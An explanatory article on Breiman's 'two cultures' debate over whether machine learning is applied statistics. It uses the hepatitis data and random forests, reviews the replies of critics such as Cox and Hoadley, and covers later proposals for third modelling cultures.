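# The "two cultures" debate: is machine learning applied statistics or a separate discipline?

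## Statistics, machine learning and the terms of the dispute

The "two cultures" debate is a long-running argument among statisticians and computer scientists about whether machine learning is applied statistics or a separate discipline. Statistics is the older field and is mainly concerned with drawing conclusions from limited and noisy observations. Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs from examples. To recognise handwritten digits, for instance, a programmer supplies thousands of labelled digits and an algorithm that fits a rule to them, rather than writing the rules directly.

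Some people consider machine learning to be applied statistics, because fitting a rule to examples is estimation from noisy data. Others consider it a separate discipline, because its practitioners judge a rule by how well it predicts new cases and use no theory of how the data arose. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, takes neither side and describes machine learning as the intersection of two fields, "entirely part of statistics and entirely part of computer science".

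The debate takes its name from *Statistical Modeling*, a 2001 article by the statistician Leo Breiman. It contrasts analysts who assume a probabilistic model of how their data arose with analysts who treat that process as unknown and look at how well an algorithm predicts. The dispute over which field the subject belongs to rests on a more practical question about what evidence should persuade anyone to rely on a model. One small medical problem is enough to introduce the dozen or so technical terms that recur in the argument.

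### A small prediction problem

Breiman analysed the records of 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died and 123 survived. Each record also contains 19 other facts about the patient, such as age and blood test results. These facts are the inputs, x₁ to x₁₉, which statisticians also call covariates or predictor variables and computer scientists call features. The outcome, y, is whether the patient died or survived. The task is to predict y for a new patient from that patient's x.

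A lazy rule sets the standard. Anyone who predicts survival for every patient is wrong 32 times in 155, an error rate of 20.6%. A method that cannot beat this figure has got nothing useful out of the 19 variables. (The lazy rule is also worthless to a doctor, since it never predicts a death. A plain error rate counts a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad.)

Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for a yes–no outcome. It starts from an assumed equation for p, the probability that a patient dies:

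log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₉x₁₉

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of death. The b's are the model's parameters, unknown numbers that the analyst estimates from the data, usually by choosing the values that make the observed deaths and survivals most probable. Each parameter can be interpreted separately. For example, b₃ is the change in the log-odds when x₃ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. If the equation describes the disease poorly, that interpretation is also in doubt.

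A decision tree uses a branching series of yes–no questions instead of such an equation. For instance, it might ask whether a blood protein is below some level and, if it is, whether the patient is over fifty. An algorithm grows the tree by trying every variable and every cut-off, keeping the split that best separates patients who died from those who survived, and then repeating this within each of the two groups. The groups at the ends of the branches are called leaves, and the prediction for a new patient is the more common outcome in the leaf where that patient lands.

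A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed curve to the result and passes it on to the next layer. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the examples. A network with a single unit and the right curve is exactly the logistic regression above. Analysts from the two cultures can therefore use the same formula, but they differ in what they assume about it and how they check it.

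### Measuring error on new patients

A tree-growing algorithm can keep splitting until every leaf holds one patient. The tree then "predicts" all 155 outcomes perfectly, unless two patients with identical records had different outcomes. It will do much worse on new patients, because many of the later splits fit chance patterns in this sample. This is called overfitting, and it makes the error on the training set, the data used to build the model, understate the error on new patients. Analysts therefore keep some data, called a held-out test set, out of model building and use it only to measure predictive error.

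A test set estimates the generalization error, which is the expected error on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. In symbols it is E[L(Y, φ(X))], where φ is the fitted prediction rule and L is the loss, equal to 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. Breiman also called it "infinite test set error". An infinite test set would give the generalization error exactly, while a finite one gives an estimate with sampling error.

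With 155 patients, that sampling error is serious. A test set of one tenth of the data holds 15 or 16 patients, about three of whom died. Cross-validation makes better use of the data. In its ten-part form, the analyst divides the patients into ten groups, fits the model on nine, measures the error on the tenth, repeats this until each group has been used for testing, and averages the ten results. Breiman used a similar method. He left out a random tenth of the patients, fitted the model on the rest, and did this 100 times. The average error of logistic regression was 17.4%, only about three percentage points better than the lazy rule.

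These procedures assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which Breiman described as the only assumption in the theory of algorithmic methods. Every patient is treated as a separate draw from one unchanging distribution. Two relatives who caught the disease from the same source would violate independence, and a new treatment that changed the death rate would mean that later patients came from a different distribution. Cross-validation cannot detect the second problem because it takes both its training and test cases from the earlier sample. Kass considers this the weak point, because the method treats the test data as statistically equivalent to the new data that matter. He finds that reasonable in many technological and business settings but "staggeringly strange" in most scientific ones.

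### Bias, variance and the random forest

Overfitting is one half of a trade-off that runs through both fields. It is easiest to state for a numerical outcome, say the number of days a patient spends in hospital. Imagine many samples of 155 patients and the same method fitted to each. For one particular new patient, the resulting predictions will scatter. Bias is the gap between their average and the true average outcome for patients with those inputs. Variance is the spread of the predictions around their own average. The expected squared error then splits into three parts:

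expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation in outcomes that no rule using these inputs could predict. A tree with a single split has high bias, because it is too crude, and low variance, because it changes little from sample to sample. A tree grown to one patient per leaf has low bias and high variance. For yes–no outcomes, the algebra is more complicated, but the trade-off is much the same.

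Breiman found a way to keep the low bias of large trees and reduce their variance, which was to grow many of them and combine their predictions. His best-known version is the random forest. Cutler (2010), in *Remembering Leo Breiman*, describes the procedure, on which she worked with him. For the hepatitis data it runs like this:

1. Draw 155 patients at random from the 155, putting each one back before the next draw. This is a bootstrap sample. Some patients appear in it several times, and roughly 37% (about 57 patients) do not appear at all.
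2. Grow a large tree on the sample. At each split, pick a few of the variables at random and use the best split that those variables allow. Breiman's default for classification is the square root of the number of variables, here about 4 of the 19.
3. Repeat both steps to get many trees. Breiman's own illustration has 50 or 100.
4. Run a new patient down every tree, count each tree's prediction as one vote, and predict the outcome with the most votes.

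The random choice in step 2 looks like a handicap, and for a single tree it is one. Its value appears in the average. If each of B trees has variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

ρv + (1 − ρ)v / B

Growing more trees shrinks only the second term. The first shrinks when the trees become less alike, which happens when one strong variable cannot be used for the top split in every tree. The patients missing from each bootstrap sample also provide a ready-made test set for the tree grown without them.

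No one can interpret a random forest of 100 trees the way they can interpret the coefficients of a logistic regression. Much of the dispute after 2001 was about how much this matters.

### From Snow and Tukey to Breiman

The phrase "two cultures" predates this debate. The novelist and former physicist C. P. Snow used it as the title of a lecture at Cambridge. Snow (1959), in *The Two Cultures*, placed literary intellectuals at one pole of Western intellectual life and scientists at the other, with "a gulf of mutual incomprehension" between them. Breiman's reference list does not include the lecture, but *Data Science from 1963 to 2012* (2023) identifies it as the source he adapted. Snow conceded that some of his critics wanted at least three cultures, and told his audience, "The number 2 is a very dangerous number". He kept to two because he wanted something more than a metaphor but much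 less than a map. The statistician Emanuel Parzen raised the same objection in his reply to Breiman, saying that statistics has many cultures.

Breiman's complaint also had a forerunner within statistics, as He and Wang (2021) point out in *Comments on "Two Cultures"*. John Tukey worked at Princeton and Bell Telephone Laboratories, and Hand (2023) credits him with the box plot and the word "bit". Tukey (1962) opened *The Future of Data Analysis* with the words, "For a long time I have thought I was a statistician". He had come to feel that his real interest was data analysis, which included planning data collection, interpreting results, and whatever parts of mathematical statistics applied to actual data. Inference from a sample to a population was one part of this wider field.

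Tukey argued that data analysis was a science because its ultimate test was experience, rather than logical consistency as in mathematics. He therefore advised data analysts to prefer usefulness to security and to accept being wrong moderately often. He complained that many of his colleagues could not begin without a probability model and a parameter to estimate, although analysis could properly "precede probability models". He recalled that when he suggested at a meeting that statisticians look at how people actually analyse data, an eminent colleague warned that young statisticians should not do too much of this, since it might distort their ideas.

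*Mere Renovation is Too Little Too Late* (2015), a paper on the teaching of statistics, treats Breiman's algorithmic approach as a computer-aided extension of Tukey's exploratory data analysis, because both rely on empirical exploration and neither needs a probability model. The comparison is right about what the two men rejected, but Tukey still wanted confidence statements and significance tests for confirming results, while Breiman judged models mainly by their accuracy on held-out data.

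A community that judged models by Breiman's test formed in the mid-1980s, when neural networks and decision trees became practical tools. Breiman describes its members as young computer scientists, physicists and engineers "plus a few aging statisticians". They worked on speech, images, handwriting and financial markets, for which no one could write down a believable probability model, and they met at the yearly Neural Information Processing Systems conference. According to *Statistics at a Crossroads* (He, Madigan and colleagues, 2019), the name "machine learning" spread through artificial intelligence researchers in the same decade, and by the 1990s it had become clear that the field's methods and principles were close to those of statistics, if not identical.

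Breiman wrote that this development took place largely outside statistics, but the history of the decision tree complicates his account. Olshen (2010), in another memoir titled *Remembering Leo Breiman*, traces similar tree methods to a 1963 article in a statistics journal. Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac recalled in his comment on Breiman's article that engineers there were sorting borrowers with hand-built trees in the 1960s and 1970s and judging the results on a test sample. The book that made trees a standard tool, *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984), had four authors: Breiman, Olshen, the statistician Charles Stone and the physicist Jerome Friedman. According to Cutler, they apparently wrote a book because they thought the standard statistical journals were unlikely to take the work. Breiman's description seems to fit the readers of the new methods better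 than their inventors.

Breiman moved between academic theory and applied work more than once. He took a degree in physics, then a doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley in 1954, and won tenure at the University of California, Los Angeles, as a probability theorist. He grew tired of theory, resigned, and spent the next thirteen years as a consultant, though he had no formal training in statistics.

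Two projects for the US Environmental Protection Agency show what Breiman learned in those years. The first was to forecast Los Angeles ozone levels twelve hours ahead, using seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. He fitted large regressions to the first five years and tested them on the last two, but the project failed because the final rule gave too many false alarms. The second was to tell from a compound's mass spectrum (a record of the weights of its fragments) whether it contained chlorine. He had 30,000 compounds and set aside 5,000 at random as a test set. The standard methods required the same number of inputs for every case, but the spectra varied in length. A decision tree built from 1,500 yes–no questions, based on chemists' knowledge of chlorine, was right 95% of the time both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

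The random test set measured accuracy on more compounds of the same sort, while the ozone test set measured whether a rule fitted to the past would hold in later years, which is usually harder to achieve. Breiman concluded from all his consulting that accuracy on a test set is the criterion of a good model. This was a natural conclusion because his clients were paying for predictions, and Kass finds it unsurprising given that history.

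In the late 1970s a prominent Berkeley statistician visited Breiman in Los Angeles, and Breiman explained the decision tree to him. The visitor's first question was "What's the model for the data?" In 1980 Breiman joined the statistics department at Berkeley. The journals he began to read there seemed remote from anything he had done as a consultant, because article after article opened by assuming a model that had generated the data.

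## Breiman's distinction between data models and algorithmic models

Breiman's article begins by describing a box in which nature connects input variables x to a response y. An analyst with records of x and y may want to predict the response to future inputs, or to learn something about how nature produces it. Breiman calls these goals prediction and information, and he divides statisticians by what they put inside the box when pursuing them.

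In the data modelling culture, analysts fill the box with an assumed random mechanism:

response = f(inputs, random noise, parameters)

In the data modeling culture, the usual models are linear regression for numerical outcomes, logistic regression for yes–no outcomes and the Cox model for survival times. The analyst estimates the parameters and uses the fitted equation both to predict and to explain. Validation is a yes-or-no judgment based on a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether the data are compatible with the assumed model, and a search of the residuals (the differences between observed and fitted outcomes) for patterns the model has missed. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to this culture.

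In the algorithmic modelling culture, analysts treat the process that links the inputs x to the response y as complex and unknown. They look for a function f(x), such as a decision tree or a neural network, that predicts y well, and they validate it by its predictive accuracy. Breiman estimated that 2% of statisticians belonged to this culture, along with many people in other fields.

Both percentages are guesses, and Breiman cited no survey to support them. Bradley Efron, a Stanford statistician who commented on the article, replied that the prediction culture around Stanford was a lot bigger than 2%. Eloyan (2021), in *Considerations Across Three Cultures*, suspects that this culture has grown since, but admits having no data. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, report that most young statisticians looking for faculty jobs now list machine learning as a research interest,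 and that their own students are mostly puzzled that anyone found Breiman's article controversial.

### The case against relying on data models

Breiman's argument has four steps:

1. A conclusion drawn from a fitted model is a conclusion about the model. It is true of nature only if the model imitates nature well.
2. The usual checks on a data model, goodness-of-fit tests and residual plots, seldom expose a poor imitation when there are more than a few inputs.
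3. Models that give contradictory accounts of nature can therefore all pass, and a yes–no check cannot rank them.
4. Accuracy on new cases shows directly how closely a model's outputs match nature's, and it gives a score by which to rank models.

Breiman illustrates the opening step with a study of whether a university's faculty salaries showed sex discrimination. A well-known statistician fitted a linear regression of salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. But the 5% figure assumes the model is correct. If salaries followed the linear equation and gender had no effect, a coefficient this large would turn up less than one time in twenty. If pay instead rose steeply for the first few publications and then levelled off, and men and women differed in how much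 they had published, the gender coefficient could reflect part of that curve. Breiman complained that analysts published hundreds and perhaps thousands of such results without checking whether a linear model fitted.

Breiman's evidence that checking a model's fit would often not have helped is of mixed quality. He reports, without giving figures, that he once simulated a regression problem with seven inputs and a controlled amount of nonlinearity, and that standard tests did not reject the linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. He also recalls that William Cleveland, who helped to found residual analysis, conceded at a 1993 Berkeley seminar that the method cannot detect a poor fit beyond four or five dimensions. The strongest support is a theoretical result by Peter Bickel, Ya'acov Ritov and Thomas Stoker, who showed that goodness-of-fit tests have very little chance of rejecting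 a wrong model unless the analyst specifies in advance the kind of departure to look for.

A test that checks for every possible flaw in a model at once is weak at detecting any one of them, partly because there are so many. The nineteen inputs in the hepatitis data, for example, form 171 different pairs. The product of any pair might belong in the true equation, and there are already more of these products than patients. An analyst who suspects one particular flaw can still test for it, so there is still room for careful data modelling. Even Breiman's sternest critic, the Oxford statistician David Cox, agreed that unfocused tests of a model's adequacy are rarely helpful.

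Kass objects to Breiman's premise that a model is a claim about the mechanism that generated the data. Breiman used the word "mechanism" 14 times, by Kass's count. Kass thinks hardly any model could meet this standard. In his view, a model describes the regularity and variability in data for a particular purpose, and it is good enough if its estimates and standard errors are roughly right. This weakens the complaint that data models are false, since few statisticians believe they are true. It does not answer the complaint about the salary study, because nobody knew whether the model was good enough to find out whether gender affected pay.

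The ozone and chlorine projects from Breiman's consulting years show what measuring accuracy on new cases can add to standard tests of fit. In the ozone project, his team discarded variables from the regressions, added squares and products of the rest, and pruned the equation again. The standard tests no longer apply after that much adjustment, but the false alarms were still evident when the equation was tested on two held-out years. In the chlorine project, the results on held-out compounds were equally clear and favoured the decision tree.

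The two projects do not show that algorithmic models are better in general. The ozone failure was a failure of linear regression, and Breiman regretted that he could not try again with newer tools. The projects also provide no evidence about his boldest conclusion, that higher predictive accuracy goes with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted forecasts and classifications. In the chlorine project, the model used information about the mechanism rather than producing it, because the tree's questions drew on what chemists already knew. Breiman based his conclusion on medical and genetic data, and he discussed the hepatitis records in most detail.

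### Which variables matter in hepatitis

Other researchers had already studied these 155 patients. Peter Gregory of Stanford Medical School concluded that variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 were important, and estimated an error rate of about 20%. Persi Diaconis and Efron then drew 500 bootstrap samples from the records and repeated a similar variable selection on each. They found that none of Gregory's four variables was selected in more than 60% of the samples, and warned readers not to take the original list too seriously.

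Breiman first ran a logistic regression on all 19 variables and ranked them in the usual way, by dividing each coefficient by its standard error. Variables 7 and 11 ranked highest. When he refitted the regression with only those two, its error rate was higher than if he had simply predicted survival for everyone.

He then grew a random forest and measured each variable's importance by a different method. For each tree, he took the patients missing from its bootstrap sample, shuffled the values of one variable among them, and ran them down the tree again. If the tree depends on that variable, shuffling it causes more mistakes. By this measure, variables 12 and 17 were clearly the most important. A forest using either one alone was almost as accurate as the full forest, and using both did no better than using one. The two were highly correlated, and Breiman concluded that either variable provides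 virtually all of the predictive capability.

The table gives his error rates, with each rate also converted into a number of patients out of 155.

| Prediction rule | Error rate | Patients misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Survival for everyone | 20.6% | 32 |
| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% | 27 |
| Logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 | 22.9% | 35 |
| Logistic regression, variable 17 | 19.3% | 30 |
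| Logistic regression, variable 12 | 15.7% | 24 |
| Random forest, variable 12 or variable 17 | 14.3% | 22 |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% | 19 |

The gap between the full forest and the full logistic regression is 5.1 percentage points, or about eight patients. Breiman correctly described it as a relative reduction of almost 30%, but gave no standard error. Averaging over 100 random splits removes most of the variation from how the patients were divided, but not the variation from which 155 patients were in the data set.

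The logistic regression on variable 12 alone made fewer errors than the one on all 19 variables. Much of the full regression's error seems to have come from estimating 19 coefficients from only 32 deaths, rather than from the logistic equation itself. With variable 12 as the only input, the forest's error rate is 1.4 points lower than the regression's, a difference of about two patients. Both single-variable figures are probably slightly optimistic, because Breiman chose variable 12 using the same patients he tested it on. "Virtually all" is also an overstatement, since the single-variable forest achieves about three quarters of the full forest's improvement on the lazy rule.

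Breiman also suggested why the bootstrap samples had given such unstable results. Variables 12 and 17 are stand-ins for each other, he argued, so a selection procedure that picks one leaves out the other, and each is automatically selected less than 50% of the time. Diaconis and Efron had listed the variables selected in ten of their samples, and one of the pair appeared in seven. The 50% figure is slightly off, because two variables that never appear together could still be chosen 70% and 20% of the time. But the general idea is reasonable, and anyone can test it by counting how often either variable was selected.

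In his comment, Efron reported that either variable 12 or variable 17 appeared as important in 60% of the bootstrap simulations, while variable 19 appeared in 59% by itself, the most for any single variable. Yet the forest had singled out 12 and 17 and passed over 19. Efron asked in what sense any of the three was "important" or "not important", and he thought that prediction methods raised this question without answering it. Breiman replied that he had puzzled over the meaning of importance on and off for a long time, and he agreed that it had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

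Later work has made the forest's ranking look less secure. Mentch and Hooker explain that shuffling one variable also breaks its connection with the other inputs. If variables 12 and 17 normally rise and fall together, shuffling 12 produces combinations of values that no real patient had, and the trees have to extrapolate to them. In their studies, this tended to inflate the importance scores of correlated pairs, and they recommend against using the method at all. They prefer to rebuild the model without the variable, or with a shuffled version of it, and compare the results. Breiman's single-variable forests were a partial check of this kind, but he did not report a forest grown without both 12 and 17, which would have shown whether the 17 remaining variables could replace them.

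Even rebuilding has a limit, because a variable can improve a prediction without having any connection to the outcome. Mentch and Hooker describe experiments in which adding columns of pure noise to the data made forests more accurate. They distinguish between asking what helps an algorithm and asking what real-world process produced the data. They write that the question Breiman had objected to, "What is your model for the data?", becomes essential when asking about that process.

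The hepatitis example therefore supports part of Breiman's argument. Testing showed the weakness of a ranking (variables 7 and 11) that an analyst might have published based on the model's coefficients. The example gives much weaker support to the idea that the more accurate model had found the right variables.

### Cox and the meaning of "mainstream"

Cox introduced the Cox model, one of Breiman's standard examples of a data model. In a comment printed with the article, he wrote that Breiman's critique of mainstream statistics was based partly on a caricature, though a good one that exposed real weaknesses. Breiman had described analysts who choose a default model, fit it and run the standard checks. Cox said that serious analysis starts from an issue, a question or a scientific hypothesis. In his view, the crucial step is to choose a model that translates the question into a form that data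 can answer, and this choice doesn't depend mainly on how well the model fits.

Cox treated significance tests and confidence intervals as guides that show the uncertainty under idealised conditions, and so often understate the real uncertainty. He also listed problems that arise before any model is fitted, such as biased collection of cases, large measurement errors and missing records, and he found it hard to see how to handle some of these without a probability model. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a purely empirical approach is sometimes better, such as in short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting. He thought it less suitable for predictions about conditions unlike those in the data.

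Cox warned that journals are a poor guide to how statisticians work, because their papers mostly analyse data to illustrate a technique. The only way to judge is to look at specific cases. Kass gives a good example, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's study of the *Federalist* papers, 85 political essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published under one pseudonym. Historians disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison had written 12 of them. Mosteller and Wallace counted occurrences of 165 selected words in the essays, used 70 essays of known authorship to estimate how often each man used each word, and calculated how strongly the counts in each disputed essay favoured one author. The evidence for Madison was decisive for ten essays and strong for the other two.

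They then tested their result by examining whether a few words had too much influence and what would happen if word counts were correlated. They also checked their conclusions against simpler methods that did not need their assumptions about the distribution of counts, and discussed the possibility of fraud or gross error over two pages. All of this work is part of data modelling, and a goodness-of-fit test is only a small part of it.

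Breiman replied that he agreed about starting with an objective, and had never worked on a project that began with a pile of data and no purpose. He also accepted that data models are appropriate when the science is understood well enough that only the parameters are unknown, or when there is too little data for anything more ambitious. He said the remaining disagreement was about what "mainstream" meant. If it means the people who analyse data, most of them use standard software packages, and he guessed that these users outnumber analysts of Cox's kind by at least 100 to 1. He suggested counting the licences for SAS, a widely used statistics package, as evidence.

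Breiman also looked for estimates of predictive accuracy in a book by Cox and Nanny Wermuth. One example used seven explanatory variables to model blood sugar control in 68 diabetes patients. Cox and Wermuth checked their regressions with residual plots. The model accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes (an R² of 0.34), which they called reasonably large for the field. Breiman found no estimate of predictive accuracy in this example or the chapter's other three.

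The 98% in Breiman's article referred to statisticians, but his answer about "mainstream" relies on software licences, whose users are mostly doctors, engineers and social scientists. Cox had already conceded that non-statisticians, and statisticians short of time, often work much as Breiman described. Cox doubted that better analysis would change many of their conclusions, and suspected that weak data and poor study design did more harm. Neither man had evidence about how often each problem occurs.

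Later experience suggests that Breiman and Cox were accurately describing different people. In *Returning to its roots*, Zhao (2021) recalls serving in a free statistics clinic at the University of Cambridge. Clients usually begin by asking how to fit a certain model to their dataset, and Zhao asks why they want to fit it. Often a supervisor or collaborator has given them both the data and the model. When Zhao suggests a model better suited to the scientific problem, they are rarely interested, usually because no ready-made software exists for it. Breiman's description fits the clients, while Cox's fits the statistician. Zhao adds that some younger statisticians now default to a neural network in the same way.

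### A logistic regression with 162 weights

In his comment on credit scoring at Fair, Isaac, Hoadley described a model that does not fit the apparent division of tools between the two cultures. The model, called a scorecard, predicts whether a borrower will repay. It divides each fact about the borrower, called a characteristic, into intervals and gives each interval a weight. The borrower's score is the sum of the weights that apply. For example, the number of late payments in the past six months might have one weight for none, another for one or two, and so on.

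Hoadley fitted the weights by logistic regression. A typical scorecard had about 15 characteristics, but he had 36 available and found that models with 27 to 36 of them all did equally well on the test sample. He chose the smallest of these, which had 27 characteristics and 162 weights, and named it the Fat Scorecard. Only one of the 162 weights was statistically significant at the 5% level, so the textbook practice of dropping insignificant weights would have removed most of the model. Hoadley called the confidence intervals useless.

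Even if none of the characteristics were related to repayment, about eight of the 162 weights should have fallen below the 5% line by chance. The overlap that complicated variables 12 and 17 probably explains why so few did. Each test measures whether the model needs that weight when all the others are present. If many characteristics carry similar information, the model can do without almost any one of them, although together they predict well.

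The Fat Scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Unusually, Hoadley also had three more test samples, taken one, two and three years later, and the Fat Scorecard beat the traditional thinner scorecard on all of them. He cautioned that this might not happen with every dataset.

The Fat Scorecard has the equation of a data model, but Hoadley treated it as an algorithmic model. Breiman gave a criterion for such cases when he replied to Parzen, who had objected to counting only two cultures. He wrote that he liked his division because it was clear-cut: "are you modeling the inside of the box or not?" He would therefore count Bayesians, who put probability distributions on both the parameters and the data, as data modellers.

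The criterion does settle the case, but only on the basis of what the analyst claims about the equation. Hoadley did not claim that the weights described how people come to default, so he was not modelling the inside of the box. Another analyst could fit the same 162 weights, interpret each one as the effect of a late payment, and belong to the data modelling culture.

Kass separates two things that Breiman treated as one, the use of algorithmic methods and the assessment of models by prediction. The Fat Scorecard is assessed by prediction but makes little use of algorithmic methods. Mentch and Hooker describe an example of the opposite combination, a project that used amateur birdwatchers' records to find out whether daily temperature affects when tree swallows migrate in autumn. The researchers had 25,727 observations, each with 30 variables, from six wildlife refuges on the north-eastern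 coast of the United States.

Temperature falls steadily through the autumn, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the date. The researchers therefore replaced temperature with its difference from the average for that day and place. They built one collection of trees on the real data and another on data with this difference shuffled, then used a significance test to compare the two sets of predictions at 25 combinations of time and place in each refuge. They found strong evidence of an effect in four refuges and much weaker evidence in the northernmost and southernmost ones. They thus used an algorithmic model, with a formal test, to investigate a question about nature.

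Mentch and Hooker think that Breiman confused data models with parametric models, which have a fixed equation and a limited number of parameters. They point out that y = f(x) + noise is already a data model even if f is left completely open, and that a random forest can estimate f. The objection is fair when applied to the labels in Breiman's article, which uses logistic regression and decision trees to represent the two sides. It has less force against the criterion about the box, which applies easily to both the swallow study and the Fat Scorecard.

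### Proposals for a third category

Several authors argue that two categories are too few. Some divide the algorithmic side further, as Eloyan does by separating algorithms that people can interpret from complex ones that they can at best explain afterwards. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) rejects both of Breiman's options. It recommends interpretable machine learning for prediction and, for understanding how the data arose, methods that do not depend on any single model. *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled* (2020) proposes a framework that would combine Breiman's two categories. Three other proposals base the distinction on something else.

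In *Breiman's two cultures*, Miller, Foti and Fox (2021) add a third category, mechanistic models, which scientists derive from theory. An example is the set of differential equations for the spread of an infection through a population. They had tried to forecast blood glucose for people with type 1 diabetes, including under a different insulin dose or meal schedule. A standard time-series model and a neural network both often gave absurd answers, such as a large rise in glucose after a large dose of insulin, probably because people take insulin around meals, which raise glucose, so large doses and rises in glucose appear together in the records.

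Physiologists had a simulator with equations for insulin, glucose and carbohydrates, but it was too rigid for daily life, in which insulin sensitivity varies over the day and people make mistakes in their food diaries. Miller and colleagues kept the simulator but let its parameters change over time. A simple linear process drives the changes, and a neural network converts them into physiological quantities. The resulting model must still account for glucose through food and insulin, as the simulator does, but it is flexible enough to track a real person's glucose.

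The simulator is a data model by Breiman's criterion because it describes how nature produces the data more literally than any regression does. He had already told Cox that he accepted such models when the science was good enough. The proposal is still useful because it separates two kinds of data model. Breiman objected to equations that analysts choose for convenience and then treat as true, whereas a physiological simulator has support from outside the dataset. Even a model with that support may fail to give an answer. Miller and colleagues cite a simulation study in which a COVID-19 model that combined epidemic equations with flexible components was too flexible to reliably measure the separate effects of several public health measures.

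In *Melting together prediction and inference*, Daoud and Dubhashi (2021) describe a hybrid modelling culture that uses machine learning to estimate the effects of causes. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with a treatment and one without it, and the treatment's effect is the difference between them. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes, so they use machine learning to predict the other.

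Their toy dataset has four people. Jane and John took the treatment and had outcomes of 20 and 30. Joe and Jan did not take it and had outcomes of 25 and 22. Jane and Joe have the same value of a background variable, as do John and Jan. The procedure, known as the T-learner, fits one prediction rule to the treated people and another to the untreated. With so little data, a flexible rule copies the outcomes. It predicts that Jane would have had Joe's 25 without treatment, an effect of −5, and that John would have had Jan's 22, an effect of +8. The same reasoning gives −5 for Joe and +8 for Jan, so the average effect is 1.5.

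Daoud and Dubhashi go too far in concluding that the distinction between prediction and inference disappears. A held-out test can show that the rule for treated people predicts outcomes well for other treated people, but not that it predicts what would have happened to an untreated person under treatment, because no dataset contains that outcome. The method therefore has to assume that treatment was as good as random among people with the same background values, and accuracy on held-out data cannot verify this. Although the prediction rules are algorithmic models, the conclusion drawn from them still depends on an assumption about how the data arose.

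In *Reasoning Using Data*, Baiocchi and Rodu (2021) replace the two cultures with three ways of justifying a conclusion. Warranted reasoning relies on how the data were collected, as in a randomised trial or a random sample. Model reasoning relies on an account of how the model works. Outcome reasoning relies only on a record of good predictions. Baiocchi and Rodu think Breiman was describing the rise of outcome reasoning without fully realising it.

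The same two authors had set out the idea in more detail a year earlier. Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, trace outcome reasoning to the common task method, in which researchers compete on a shared dataset with an agreed score and a hidden test set. The Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings is a well-known example. Such a contest can show that one algorithm performs better than another on those data. Mistakes cost little, because the losing team adjusts its algorithm and tries again. Outside the contest that may not be true, so they set four conditions for relying on outcomes alone in real use:

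- **Measurement:** someone can compare the predictions with what actually happens.
- **Adaptability:** someone can change the algorithm soon enough for the change to be useful.
- **Resilience:** the people affected can tolerate the errors that build up in the meantime.
- **Agnosis:** those people can accept an algorithm that may conflict with what they believe about the problem.

If any of the four conditions fails, the user also needs model reasoning. Rodu and Baiocchi acknowledge that whether the conditions hold depends on who is asked. An algorithm may meet all four for a trading firm with large reserves but be unacceptable to the manager of a family's savings, because the family cannot afford the same losses or wants to know that the trades agree with its ethical views.

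These conditions fit Hoadley's scorecards better than the picture of the box does. Lenders find out who repays, and Fair, Isaac rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months. A large lender can absorb some bad loans in between. The condition that fails is agnosis, because a record of accurate predictions was necessary but not enough to sell the product. Hoadley reports that clients insisted on formulas they could interpret, and that lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve a scorecard before anyone could use it. The company therefore required, for example, that a score never rise as certain kinds of late payment increased.

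The hepatitis random forest would be harder to justify. Breiman's biostatistician friends told him that doctors can interpret logistic regression and would choose it over a more accurate black box, which is a failure of agnosis. A hospital with a few dozen such patients a year would also take a long time to learn that a rule had stopped working, and the errors in the meantime could include failures to predict deaths. Rodu and Baiocchi (2025) addressed the question in *When are "Black box" algorithms justified?*, presented in a session on forensic algorithms at a world statistics congress. Black boxes are even harder to justify in forensic work, because a crime laboratory seldom learns for certain whether its identification was right.

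## Whether algorithmic models predict better

Judging models by predictive accuracy favours algorithmic models only if they are more accurate. Breiman believed they usually are. He graded random forests A+ as predictors and single decision trees B, and wrote that linear regression is usually less accurate than a neural network. The hepatitis records are too few to show whether he was right, but he also had larger comparisons.

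### Breiman's own comparisons

Breiman compared random forests with single decision trees on ten datasets, most from a public repository. For the five smaller ones, he estimated the error the same way as for the hepatitis patients. The five larger ones came with separate test sets.

| Dataset | Cases | Error, single tree | Error, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 699 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
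| Ionosphere | 351 | 11.2% | 5.5% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass | 214 | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Soybean | 683 | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Letters | 20,000 | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Satellite | 6,435 | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| Shuttle | 58,000 | 0.062% | 0.007% |
| DNA | 3,186 | 6.2% | 3.9% |
| Digits | 9,298 | 17.1% | 6.2% |

The random forest made fewer errors than the single tree on every data set, but by widely varying amounts. On the letters data, it made almost three quarters fewer errors. On the diabetes data, the gain was 1.1 percentage points, or about eight people in 768. On the shuttle data, the tree made nine errors in 14,500 test cases and the forest made one, so the large ratio reflects a difference of only eight cases.

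These results are good evidence that a forest predicts better than a single tree. Both are algorithmic models, so the results provide no evidence about whether algorithmic models predict better than data models.

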